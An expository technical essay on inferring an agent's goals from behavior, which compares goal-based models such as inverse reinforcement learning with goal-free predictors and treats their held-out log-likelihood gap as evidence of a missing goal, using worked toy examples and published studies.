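# The predictive gap between goal-based models and unconstrained behavior predictors as a sign of a missing goal

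## What is compared, and why would a gap point to a missing goal?

Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer an agent's goals from its behavior, whether the agent is a person, a laboratory animal, a robot or a program. They usually list the goals the agent might have, calculate how an agent with each goal would behave, and choose the goal whose predictions best match the observed behavior. This method always selects a goal from the list, even if the agent's real goal is not on it. In that case, the result is the wrong goal that fits best, and it looks much like a correct answer.

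One check is to predict the same behavior again with a flexible statistical model that assumes nothing about goals. If the flexible model does much better on behavior that neither model was fitted to, the behavior contains a pattern that none of the listed goals accounts for. The flexible model's advantage is the predictive gap. The list of goals (or the family of reward functions, if the list is too long to write out) is the candidate set, and a missing goal is one that shapes the agent's behavior but isn't in that set. A missing goal will often leave a gap, but inferring a missing goal from a gap is less reliable, as a choice between two corridors shows.

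### Goal models

A policy gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each situation. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives the agent's numerical payoff for each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how econometrics and machine learning connect policies to reward functions. Both fields start from an agent that picks the policy with the largest expected total payoff over time, with later payoffs counting for less.

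Taken literally, this predicts an agent that does the same thing every time it meets the same situation. Very little behaves like that, so a goal model, meaning a model that predicts actions by assuming that the agent pursues a stated goal, has to leave room for error. The standard way is the soft-optimal policy, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

probability of action a in situation s ∝ exp( β · Q(s, a) )

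Q(s, a) is the value of the action, counting both its immediate reward and what it leads to. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with the probabilities in each situation adding up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. A negative β describes an agent that steers away from the goal.

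*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Under the soft-optimal rule, this probability is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

The observer has to fit β along with the goal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a soft-optimal policy depends on β and the reward only through their product, so halving β changes behavior in the same way as halving the reward. MacDermott and colleagues show that if β stays fixed, a mouse that never misses the cheese gets an average log-probability of −0.13 under one utility function and −0.018 under the same function doubled, even though its behavior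 is the same.

Rawat and Rust show that two accounts of where the randomness comes from lead to the same formula. In inverse reinforcement learning, the modeler gives the agent a direct preference for varied behavior. In econometrics, the agent responds deterministically to passing influences that it can observe and the observer can't. The econometric account is more useful here because it makes "random" mean "random given what the observer recorded".

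Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers goals from behavior. It searches a family of reward functions for the one whose optimal or soft-optimal policy best matches the observed behavior. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A driver who takes a longer route to pass a particular bakery wants something that isn't on that list. The family must still be limited somehow, because otherwise some reward function would reproduce whatever the agent does.

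### Predictors with no goals in them

The simplest alternative to a goal-based model is behavioral cloning, which copies the agent by training a model to predict its action in each situation. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would look for the reward behind the turn. The agent doesn't have to be skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, follow custom in calling it the "expert", but stress that its policy is arbitrary and that they do not assume it is optimal. Cloning is a useful check on goal-based models because it works equally well, or badly, whether or not the agent has a goal.

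A sequence model is a behavioral cloner that predicts the next item in a sequence from everything that came before. Language models are the familiar case. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training one to predict the next fragment of text is behavioral cloning in which the "situation" is the whole preceding text. If an agent's choices depend on its history, a model that takes only the present moment as input can't reproduce them, however much data it gets. *Centaur* (2024) applies sequence modeling to people, using a large language model trained further on human choices in psychology experiments and then tested on participants it had not been trained on.

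Economists make the same distinction between "structural" models, which infer preferences, and "reduced-form" models, which only summarize behavior. An unconstrained predictor is any model that maps situations or histories directly to action probabilities without using a goal. The term "unconstrained" is not strictly accurate, since every such model has some limit on the patterns it can represent.

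### The gap

Goal-based models and unconstrained predictors both assign probabilities to an agent's actions, so we can score them the same way. The score for each action the agent chose is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An action given a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one given 0.2 scores −1.61. The average of these scores is the log-likelihood per decision, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the model's loss is the same number with the sign reversed.

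The model should be scored on actions that were not used to fit it, which makes the score a held-out log-likelihood. Otherwise a flexible model can do well by memorizing. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, found a clear case while building CORE, a memory-based model of human choice. They fitted CORE to 7 million choices from 137 experiments, with its input written as phonemes. When they switched to the text units that most language models use, the total log-likelihood improved by about 162,000 on the training data but got worse by about 7,000 on the held-out sessions.

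The predictive gap is then a subtraction:

gap = held-out log-likelihood of the unconstrained predictor − held-out log-likelihood of the best-fitting goal model

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Random Exploration is Random*, using data from 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines. In their standard model, people weigh each machine's expected reward and the information it would yield, and their choices include some random noise. The model's prediction loss was 0.543 nats per choice, compared with 0.426 to 0.477 for seven neural networks, an advantage of 0.07 to 0.12 for the networks. Some of this advantage may come from giving the networks each participant's identity as an input.

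Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the variation that the standard model treated as noise was really random. People's first free choice was harder to predict when they had six choices ahead of them than when they had one, even with the networks, which on average predicted 76 percent of these choices correctly in the long games and 82 percent in the short ones. So the standard model had counted some predictable behavior as noise, but much of the noise seems to have been random. A useful measure of what a goal model misses should count only the predictable part.

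### Why the agent's randomness cancels

The gap does this, at least on average, and a few lines of algebra show it. Write π for the agent's true policy, g for the fitted goal model and f for the unconstrained predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(π, g) = average of [ log π(a|s) − log g(a|s) ]

The average is over the situations the agent meets and the actions it then takes. It is the extra loss from predicting with g instead of the agent's true behavior, π. It is zero if g matches π in every situation the agent meets, and positive otherwise.

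Even a perfect predictor has some loss if the agent's choices are partly random. Call this noise floor H(π). The expected loss of any model is then the noise floor plus the model's own divergence from the truth. Both models face the same decisions, so the noise floor is the same for both, and it drops out when one subtracts:

expected gap = [ H(π) + KL(π, g) ] − [ H(π) + KL(π, f) ] = KL(π, g) − KL(π, f)

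Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same identity to whole trajectories to compare a fitted policy with the best one in its class. The identity holds whenever the agent's entropy (H) is finite, which is always the case when the numbers of actions and steps are finite.

KL(π, g) is the goal model's misfit. The observer can't calculate it because π is unknown. But KL(π, f) is never negative, so the expected gap is a lower bound on the misfit, whichever predictor the observer uses. A poor predictor makes the expected gap underestimate the misfit, though on a short run of held-out decisions, chance can push the measured gap above or below its expected value.

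The bound can be very loose, because flexible models don't always predict better. Binz and Schulz found that CORE, whose structure comes from established principles of memory and learning, predicted held-out choices better than a Transformer (the standard architecture for sequence models) of matched configuration in all 62 studies they used. It beat Centaur in 47 of the 62. CORE has no goals in it, so this isn't a predictive gap in the sense used here, but the same problem can arise with goal models. An observer who relied on a predictor as weak as that Transformer could measure a zero or negative gap even for a goal model that fits poorly.

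Some of the misfit may also have nothing to do with the candidate set. Let g* be the best goal model that the set contains, with the best goal and the best β. Then

KL(π, g) = KL(π, g*) + [ KL(π, g) − KL(π, g*) ]

KL(π, g*) is the error that the candidate set can't remove with any amount of data. The bracket is the extra error from using g instead of g*, because there was too little data or the search stopped short. A missing goal shows up only in KL(π, g*). For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories, even when no reward in the family reproduces the agent's behavior. Their proof covers a problem with a single optimum. There is no such guarantee when the utility function is a neural network, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their own search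 may miss the best one. If it does, part of a gap could just be the result of bad optimization.

### The lamp

An agent stands at a fork and picks the left or the right corridor. The observer has thought of one goal, getting an item at the end of the right corridor, which is worth +1 if the agent succeeds and −1 otherwise. A lamp at the fork is on at random half the time. When the lamp is off, the agent goes right with probability 0.8, and a goal model with β = ln 2 gives exactly this probability, as it did for the mouse. When the lamp is on, the agent goes left with probability 0.8.

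The lamp has no bearing on the item in the goal model, so the model gives the same probability q of going right whether the lamp is on or off. The agent goes right half the time across the two conditions, so the model's expected log-likelihood is ½ log q + ½ log(1 − q), which peaks at q = ½. The best-fitting β is therefore 0, and an observer with only this model would conclude that the agent doesn't care about the item. An unconstrained predictor with the lamp among its inputs can learn the true probabilities.

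| | Agent's true policy | Best goal model (β = 0) | Predictor with the lamp as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of right, lamp off | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of right, lamp on | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss in nats per decision | 0.500 (noise floor) | 0.693 | 0.500 |

The gap is 0.193 nats per decision, which equals the misfit because this predictor is perfect. If the predictor had learned probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, its loss would be 0.526 nats per decision and the gap would fall to 0.167, but the misfit would still be 0.193.

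An unlucky fit could also have made the goal model worse. If the observer had fitted it to a handful of decisions, all made with the lamp off, and got β = ln 2, its loss on the full mix of decisions would be 0.916 nats. Its misfit would be 0.416 nats, with 0.193 from the candidate set and 0.223 from the unlucky fit.

A gap of 0.193 nats per decision adds up to an expected advantage of 19.3 nats for the predictor over 100 decisions. The predictor therefore typically gives the observed run of choices a probability about e^19.3, or roughly 200 million, times higher than the goal model does.

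The gap appears only if the data include the lamp. Without it, the agent's choices look like coin flips, both models have a loss of 0.693, and the gap is zero, even though whatever sends the agent left is still there. The lamp is then one of the economists' hidden influences, and its effect is counted as part of the noise floor.

### Three explanations with the same numbers

The likelihood ratio of 2 × 10^8 compares one predictor with one goal model, and it is overwhelming evidence that the goal model is wrong about this agent. It does not compare the hypothesis that a goal is missing with the hypothesis that none is, and at least three explanations fit the table equally well.

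The agent may want something that lies at the end of the left corridor whenever the lamp is on. If β = ln 2 and the item keeps its value, the new thing has to be worth 4 on the same scale to draw the agent left 80 percent of the time. This would be a missing goal in the full sense. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores how much better a goal predicts behavior than a uniform guess does. They list among its limitations that the score can be misleadingly low when an agent aims at something nobody thought to measure. The score is zero for the agent at the fork when the item is taken as its goal.

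Or the light may turn the agent left by reflex, without the agent pursuing any outcome. Reflexes are one of several goal-free patterns that a flexible predictor picks up. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) studies a similar case in a simulated grid where the only possible goals are four colored balloons. It compares "agents", which head for a balloon with some error, with "devices", which react to whatever is directly in front of them. When the simulated object went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description predicted its path better, with a total loss of 11.3 nats against 18.2 for the device description. On another path, the object turned at every wall. There the device description had a loss of 20.1 nats against 45.6 for the agent description, and Orseau and colleagues took the behavior to be a reaction without a purpose. They are probably right, but avoiding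 walls was not one of the four goals. The margin of 25 nats shows that the object was not heading for a balloon, but it doesn't test whether the object was trying to avoid walls.

The agent may also want the item as much as ever but believe that the item moves to the left corridor whenever the lamp comes on. In that case, the candidate set already included the right goal, and the observer left out a belief. Economists can sometimes infer beliefs from choices, but they need to know the goal first. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, where researchers can safely assume that the server wants to win the game, so the choice of where to serve reveals what the server expects from each option. When the goal and the belief are both unknown, behavior alone can't show which one the observer got wrong. Rawat and Rust count 11 unknowns in the agent's rewards, beliefs and patience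 for a problem with two situations and two actions, while complete knowledge of the agent's policy provides only two numbers from which to infer them.

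## Why is a poor fit of the goal models not warning enough?

An observer could check for a missing goal without building a second model, because the fitted β already shows how closely the agent seems to follow the best goal on the list. If β is near zero even for that goal, either the agent acts almost at random or something is wrong with the observer's model. Roboticists have used a low β as a warning sign. It works in clear cases, but it can't distinguish randomness from a pattern that the goal models miss.

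### A robot that doubts its list

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes on the arm to correct its path. The robot scores paths by a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the table, and treats each push as evidence about the weights. This method fails when the person cares about something that has no feature. Someone who pushes the arm away from her body may also move it slightly toward the table. If the robot has a feature for the table but none for people's bodies, it will wrongly learn to carry cups lower.

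To catch such cases, the robot considers how much effort the person spent. It works out the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

estimated β = k / ( 2 · ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, so u is close to u* and the estimate is high. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup gets a low estimate, because a smaller push would have lowered it as much.

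To find out what counts as a low β, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one feature at a time, then estimated β with and without that feature on the robot's list. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature on the list, and close to zero without it. The robot uses these results to turn each new estimate into a probability that the push concerned something on its list. It learns less from the push when this probability is lower.

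Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks. When the feature they cared about was missing from the list, the cautious robot's paths were significantly closer to the desired ones than those of a robot that learned from every push. The two robots did about equally well when the feature was on the list.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot considers 19 goals, each a different weighting of efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. It pairs each goal with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and updates the probability of every pair. If the most likely β is below a threshold for all 19 goals, the robot flags a poor fit. It can then stop and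 ask the person what she meant, ignore the demonstration, or plan with its updated beliefs. Those beliefs will have barely changed, because when β is near 0 all the goals predict nearly the same behavior, and the demonstration can't favor one much over another.

The warning worked in the two clearest tests. When 12 people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of their demonstrations led the robot to infer the right goal with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the robot's list, the robot gave almost equal probability to all 19 goals and favored the lowest values of β.

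Two other tests went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. After one of these, the robot concluded with a high β that the person cared about the laptop, so it did not detect that a goal was missing. The opposite happened when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal that was on the list. The path the robot rated best lowers the cup to the tabletop at once, but most people lowered it gradually. One such demonstration looked noisy and didn't clearly favor any goal, although all 12 together pointed to the right one.

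Bobu and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. In their view, the biggest is that a missing goal can look like slight noise, especially if the list is so rich that some goal on it always fits fairly well. Only more, and more varied, data can expose the problem. They also say that the method can't distinguish a wrong list of goals from a wrong model of how people choose. The gradually lowered cup may be an example of a wrong model of choice, since most people departed from the optimum in the same way and the soft-optimal rule treats such departures as random.

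*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later version of this approach, gives each feature its own β to identify which features are in doubt. Behavior depends only on the product of a feature's β and its weight. If that product is near zero for distance from the laptop, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to avoid it. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. This can settle whether a listed feature matters, but the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list.

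### The same β from noise and from structure

Suppose a second agent stands at the fork with the lamp and chooses a corridor by flipping a fair coin every time, whether the lamp is on or off. The observer still considers only one goal, the item at the end of the right corridor.

| | Agent that flips a coin | Agent that responds to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting β | 0 | 0 |
| Goal model's loss (nats per decision) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
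| Loss of a perfect predictor with the lamp as input | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.193 |

The goal model treats both agents identically. Its loss on the coin flipper is entirely irreducible noise, while 0.193 nats of its loss on the other agent comes from misfit. A poor fit shows only the total loss, so the observer needs the unconstrained predictor to separate misfit from noise.

A best-fitting β of 0 is low enough to make an observer suspicious, but a missing goal can also lower β only slightly. If the lamp is on for only one decision in ten, the agent goes right 74 percent of the time overall, and the best-fitting β is 0.52, compared with 0.69 without the lamp. An observer could mistake this for an agent that wants the item and is a little careless. The gap between the goal model and the predictor is still 0.073 nats per decision. Over 100 decisions, that adds up to an expected 7.3 nats,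 or a likelihood ratio of about 1,400 in the predictor's favor.

A low β is also hard to define, because β depends on the scale of the reward. Bobu and colleagues deal with this by giving all their goals weights of the same overall size, and they suggest using simulated demonstrations to set the threshold. Even so, the most likely β was about 100 for one good demonstration of avoiding the laptop and about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together, because two people had strayed too close to the laptop. The right goal was on the list both times. The gap avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on the reward's scale and the agent's randomness cancels out.

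The gap would not have helped with the paths that avoided both the body and the laptop. If the two goals lead to the same behavior in all the data, the wrong one predicts as well as the right one, and a flexible model predicts no better. With the gradually lowered cup, a flexible model could probably learn how people lower it and produce a gap, even though the goal was on the list.

### Agents and devices

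*Agents and Devices* compares goal models with a goal-free alternative. Orseau and colleagues wanted to formalize the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. People find the physical stance more useful for planets and the intentional stance more useful for animals.

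In the formal version, devices stand for the physical stance and agents for the intentional stance. Each side of the comparison is a mixture, which averages the predictions of many models and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. In the grid with the four balloons, a device chooses a move based on the object's last move and what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 such contexts and four possible moves, so even without randomness there are about 10^14 different devices.

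The agents know the map and take a best move toward their balloon with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, they pick one of the other moves at random, however bad it is. MacDermott and colleagues, who describe the paper as the work closest to their own, instead use the soft-optimal rule, which makes serious errors rarer than minor ones.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal probability at the start and apply Bayes' rule to the observed path. The odds that the object is an agent then equal the ratio of the probabilities the two mixtures gave the path. For the object that went straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent.

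The comparison needs no held-out data, even though the device mixture is very flexible. The probability of a whole path is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is a prediction based only on earlier moves, so the mixture has to commit itself before it sees the move that it is scored on. The device mixture gives a move the probability

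(times the object made this move in this context before + 1) / (earlier visits to this context + 4)

A move therefore has a probability of 1/4 on the first visit to a context. If the object makes the same move each time, this rises to 2/5 on the second visit and 3/6 on the third. The mixture loses 3.0 nats over these three visits while learning a rule that a trained predictor would already have learned. On short paths, this loss makes the device description look worse than it would with a predictor trained on plenty of earlier behavior.

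| Path | Device loss (nats) | Agent loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random walk of 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| The same path, with agents that can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The circles and the random walk show the same contrast as the two agents at the fork. The agent mixture's loss is 1.50 nats per step on the circles and 1.44 on the random walk. Both are worse than the 1.39 nats from giving every move a probability of 1/4, so an alarm based on poor fit would go off in both cases. The device mixture's loss is only 0.72 nats per step on the circles, because they follow a pattern that the four goals don't capture. On the random walk, which has no pattern to find, its loss is 1.42, only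 slightly lower than the agent mixture's.

On the roundabout route, the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The goal models fit this path much worse than the straight one, but the device mixture fit it even worse. Here, the poor fit comes from a sloppy agent with a goal that was on the list.

The odds can mislead when both descriptions are poor. On the random walk, the device mixture's lead of 2.5 nats made "device" 92 percent probable because the calculation divides all the probability between only two answers. The lead per step, about 0.02 nats, better shows how little there was to explain.

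In the switching case, the object headed for one balloon and turned toward another before reaching it. Both balloons were on the list of goals, and the goal models lacked only the assumption that an agent can change its mind. The device mixture beat the agent mixture by 27.65 nats, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a sign of a fifth goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed a switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent mixture's loss fell by 61.84 nats, and it beat the devices by 34.18. The original gap was evidence of a real fault in the goal models, but it was less than half the improvement gained by fixing that fault, and it was not enough to identify the fault.

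### Criticism of the comparison

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to defining agents by how well a goal compresses their behavior, or equivalently, by how small a loss it gives. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behavior is already so simple to describe that a goal can't shorten the description. And because the method looks only at what a system actually does, it can mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent, since the rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues would instead ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price, while the rock would still sit there if the pipe were wider.

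Another critic is Simon McGregor, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices*. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that any behavior without randomness is the only optimal behavior for some combination of goal and beliefs. So if the observer is free to choose both, behavior alone can't show that a system is not an agent. They regard a mechanical account and a goal-based account as two explanations of the same behavior, whereas the 2018 calculation treats them as rivals whose probabilities add up to 1. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether the method can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs and pursuing a goal, instead of comparing predictions, but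 this requires access to the system's internals.

The experiments also cover only part of Dennett's idea. His intentional stance explains behavior by beliefs as well as desires, and beliefs can be false. The agents in the grid know exactly where everything is. If an object walked purposefully to where it wrongly expected a balloon, the model would therefore treat its path as a long run of random errors. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds.

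These objections weaken the claim that an object is an agent more than they weaken the case for using the comparison to check a list of goals. The four balloons don't explain why the object ran in circles, however one defines agency. But false beliefs are still a problem for the check, as when the agent at the fork wrongly expects the lamp to move the item.

### An answer that depends on the observer

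Orseau and colleagues argue that any physical system can be described either mechanically or as pursuing a goal, and that the better description depends on what the observer already knows and how easily the observer can apply each one. They therefore never meant their probability to be an objective fact about the object. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "turn on the heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. In AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the network that chooses moves only reacts to the position on the board. But describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

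Computing power matters too. If computation were unlimited, one fairly short program could work out what an agent with any given goal would do. That program is itself a device, so calling something an agent could never shorten its description by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing programs for their running time, so whether something counts as an agent depends on how much computation the observer has.

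Others have extended the argument to agency in general. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that before measuring agency, an observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

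A predictive gap is relative in the same way, but it isn't arbitrary. Two observers with the same candidate set, predictor and data will calculate the same gap. If one of them adds a goal and the gap disappears, their results differ only because their lists do, so they don't disagree about the agent. They may find it harder to agree on whether a goal is already on the list. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. If the list contains only "win the match" and the player keeps attacking when almost certain to win, a flexible model may predict the extra effort better than the goal models do. One observer could call the margin a missing goal, and another could call it a more exact version of a goal already on the list.

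## If some reward function fits any behavior, how can there be a gap?

Adding goals to the candidate set can only reduce the misfit, and allowing every possible goal always removes the gap, because any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly soft-optimal for some reward function. A gap can therefore only show that no goal in a restricted family fits the behavior, and what it means depends on the restriction.

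### A reward for every policy

Take any such policy π, and let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its probability:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

To check that π is soft-optimal for this reward at β = 1, we need the soft value V(s) of each situation, which counts future rewards and the agent's preference for varied behavior. Two equations link it to the action values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′)

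V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next situation, the sum runs over the available actions, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later payoffs count. Suppose V is 0 in every situation. The first equation then gives Q(s, a) = log π(a|s). Putting this into the second gives V(s) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as supposed, because the probabilities add up to 1. No other values of V solve both equations. The soft-optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), which equals π(a|s).

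For the agent at the fork, this reward function gives −0.22 for going right when the lamp is off and −1.61 when it is on. A perfect predictor gets the same scores for those choices. The reward function is only the policy in another form, so a goal model that uses it has no predictive gap.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same is true of Boltzmann rationality, a common variant in which Q is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterward. Any policy that gives every action some probability matches some set of action values, and any set of action values comes from some reward function.

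### Rewards that behavior can't tell apart

The reward log π isn't always an invention. If the agent really is pursuing a reward r soft-optimally with β = 1, then

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward plus a bonus for entering valuable situations and a penalty for leaving them. Along any path, the penalty for leaving a situation cancels the bonus for entering it, so on average the extra terms don't affect which policy is best. Adding such terms is called potential shaping.

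Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe the only two kinds of change to a reward that leave soft-optimal behavior the same: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the agent was observed. So with unlimited data and the right model of how the agent chooses, an observer learns a reward that ranks every policy as the true one does. If the candidate set lacks the true reward but contains a version that differs only in these ways, there is no gap, and the observer has missed nothing that matters in that environment.

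The guarantee weakens if the model of choice is wrong. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still learns a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the agent's most likely actions are always the best ones. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal agent has no such margin for error. Under all the standard models, an observer who is wrong about how much the agent values later payoffs, or about how the environment works, can infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The 2024 paper adds that very mild errors in the model of choice can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

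With an unrestricted family of rewards, none of these mistakes produces a gap. If the agent is impatient and the observer assumes it is patient, some reward still fits the behavior exactly, but it is the wrong one. If the observer allows only the true reward, the same mistake can produce a gap even though no goal is missing. The observer could try to learn the model of choice from the same data. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this doesn't work if the method favors the simplest combination of reward and choice model, because some of the simplest combinations fit the behavior without revealing what the agent wants.

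### What each restriction can reveal

MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude rewards made to fit the behavior. They mention leaving the agent's own actions out of what the reward can depend on, or penalizing complicated rewards. Using only a short list of goals or a weighted sum of features also restricts the possible rewards.

A gap shows up most readily when the list of goals is short, like the four balloons or the robot's 19 weightings. But a new goal, a finer version of a listed goal or a change of mind can all produce a gap, so it is hard to tell from the gap which of them occurred.

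When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting model matches the agent's average total for each feature and is otherwise as random as possible. A gap then means that the behavior has a pattern beyond those averages. A feature may be missing, or the listed features may matter in combination. Suppose the features at the fork are "went right" and "the lamp is on". The lamp adds the same amount to the reward for both corridors, so it can't affect the model's decision, whatever the weights. Both relevant facts are on the list, but closing the gap requires a further feature, "went right while the lamp was on".

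An observer can also allow any reward that depends on certain recorded outcomes. A gap then shows that the agent treats cases differently even though the recorded outcomes are the same. Whether the lamp agent leaves a gap depends on whether the lamp counts as part of the outcome:

| Rewards the observer allows | Best goal model's loss (nats per decision) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward for the corridor taken | 0.693 | 0.193 |
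| Any weighted sum of corridor and lamp | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Any reward for each combination of corridor and lamp | 0.500 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness shows fully only if the utility can depend on the instruction. The lamp may work like an instruction, but we can't tell from the bottom row. The rewards in that row can reproduce any behavior at the fork, so the gap would be zero whatever the agent did.

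Rewards over situations are more restrictive in larger environments. In a grid with 40 squares and four moves, a policy has 120 free parameters, but a reward that depends only on the square has 40. Under such a reward, if moves always succeed and there is no deadline, an agent that prefers square x to square y must prefer it by the same margin from every square next to both. An agent that keeps circling a block of four squares breaks this rule, because from opposite corners it makes opposite choices between the same two squares. No reward over squares can explain the circling, so it leaves a gap between the goal-based model and the unconstrained predictor, though the cause could as easily be a habit as a goal.

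A complexity penalty does not completely rule out any reward function. Suppose a reward that involves the lamp takes 20 more nats to describe than one that involves only the item. Including the lamp improves the fit by 0.193 nats per decision, so the improvement outweighs the penalty after about 104 decisions. The observer sees a gap until then. Under a penalty, a gap therefore means that no goal simple enough for the current amount of data explains the behavior.

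### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the best goal model with random choice. For a given utility function, they consider every average payoff that an agent could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. If the next situation depends only on the current situation and action, these policies are exactly the soft-optimal ones, with a different β for each payoff. MEG is the best one's advantage over guessing:

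MEG = highest value over all β of the average of Σ [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k) ]

Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions in an episode. If the goal is unknown, the maximum also runs over a family of utility functions.

The best soft-optimal policy predicts the choices of the mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. An agent that can't affect the utility scores zero.

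The algorithm raises β if the agent gets more reward on average than the model, lowers it if the agent gets less, and stops when the two averages are equal. For the lamp agent, they are equal at β = 0.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without going over a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up. They scored each policy twice, once using the true reward and once using the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

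| Policy | MEG with the true reward | MEG with the network's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with 10 percent random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Optimal, with 50 percent random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Optimal, with 90 percent random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |
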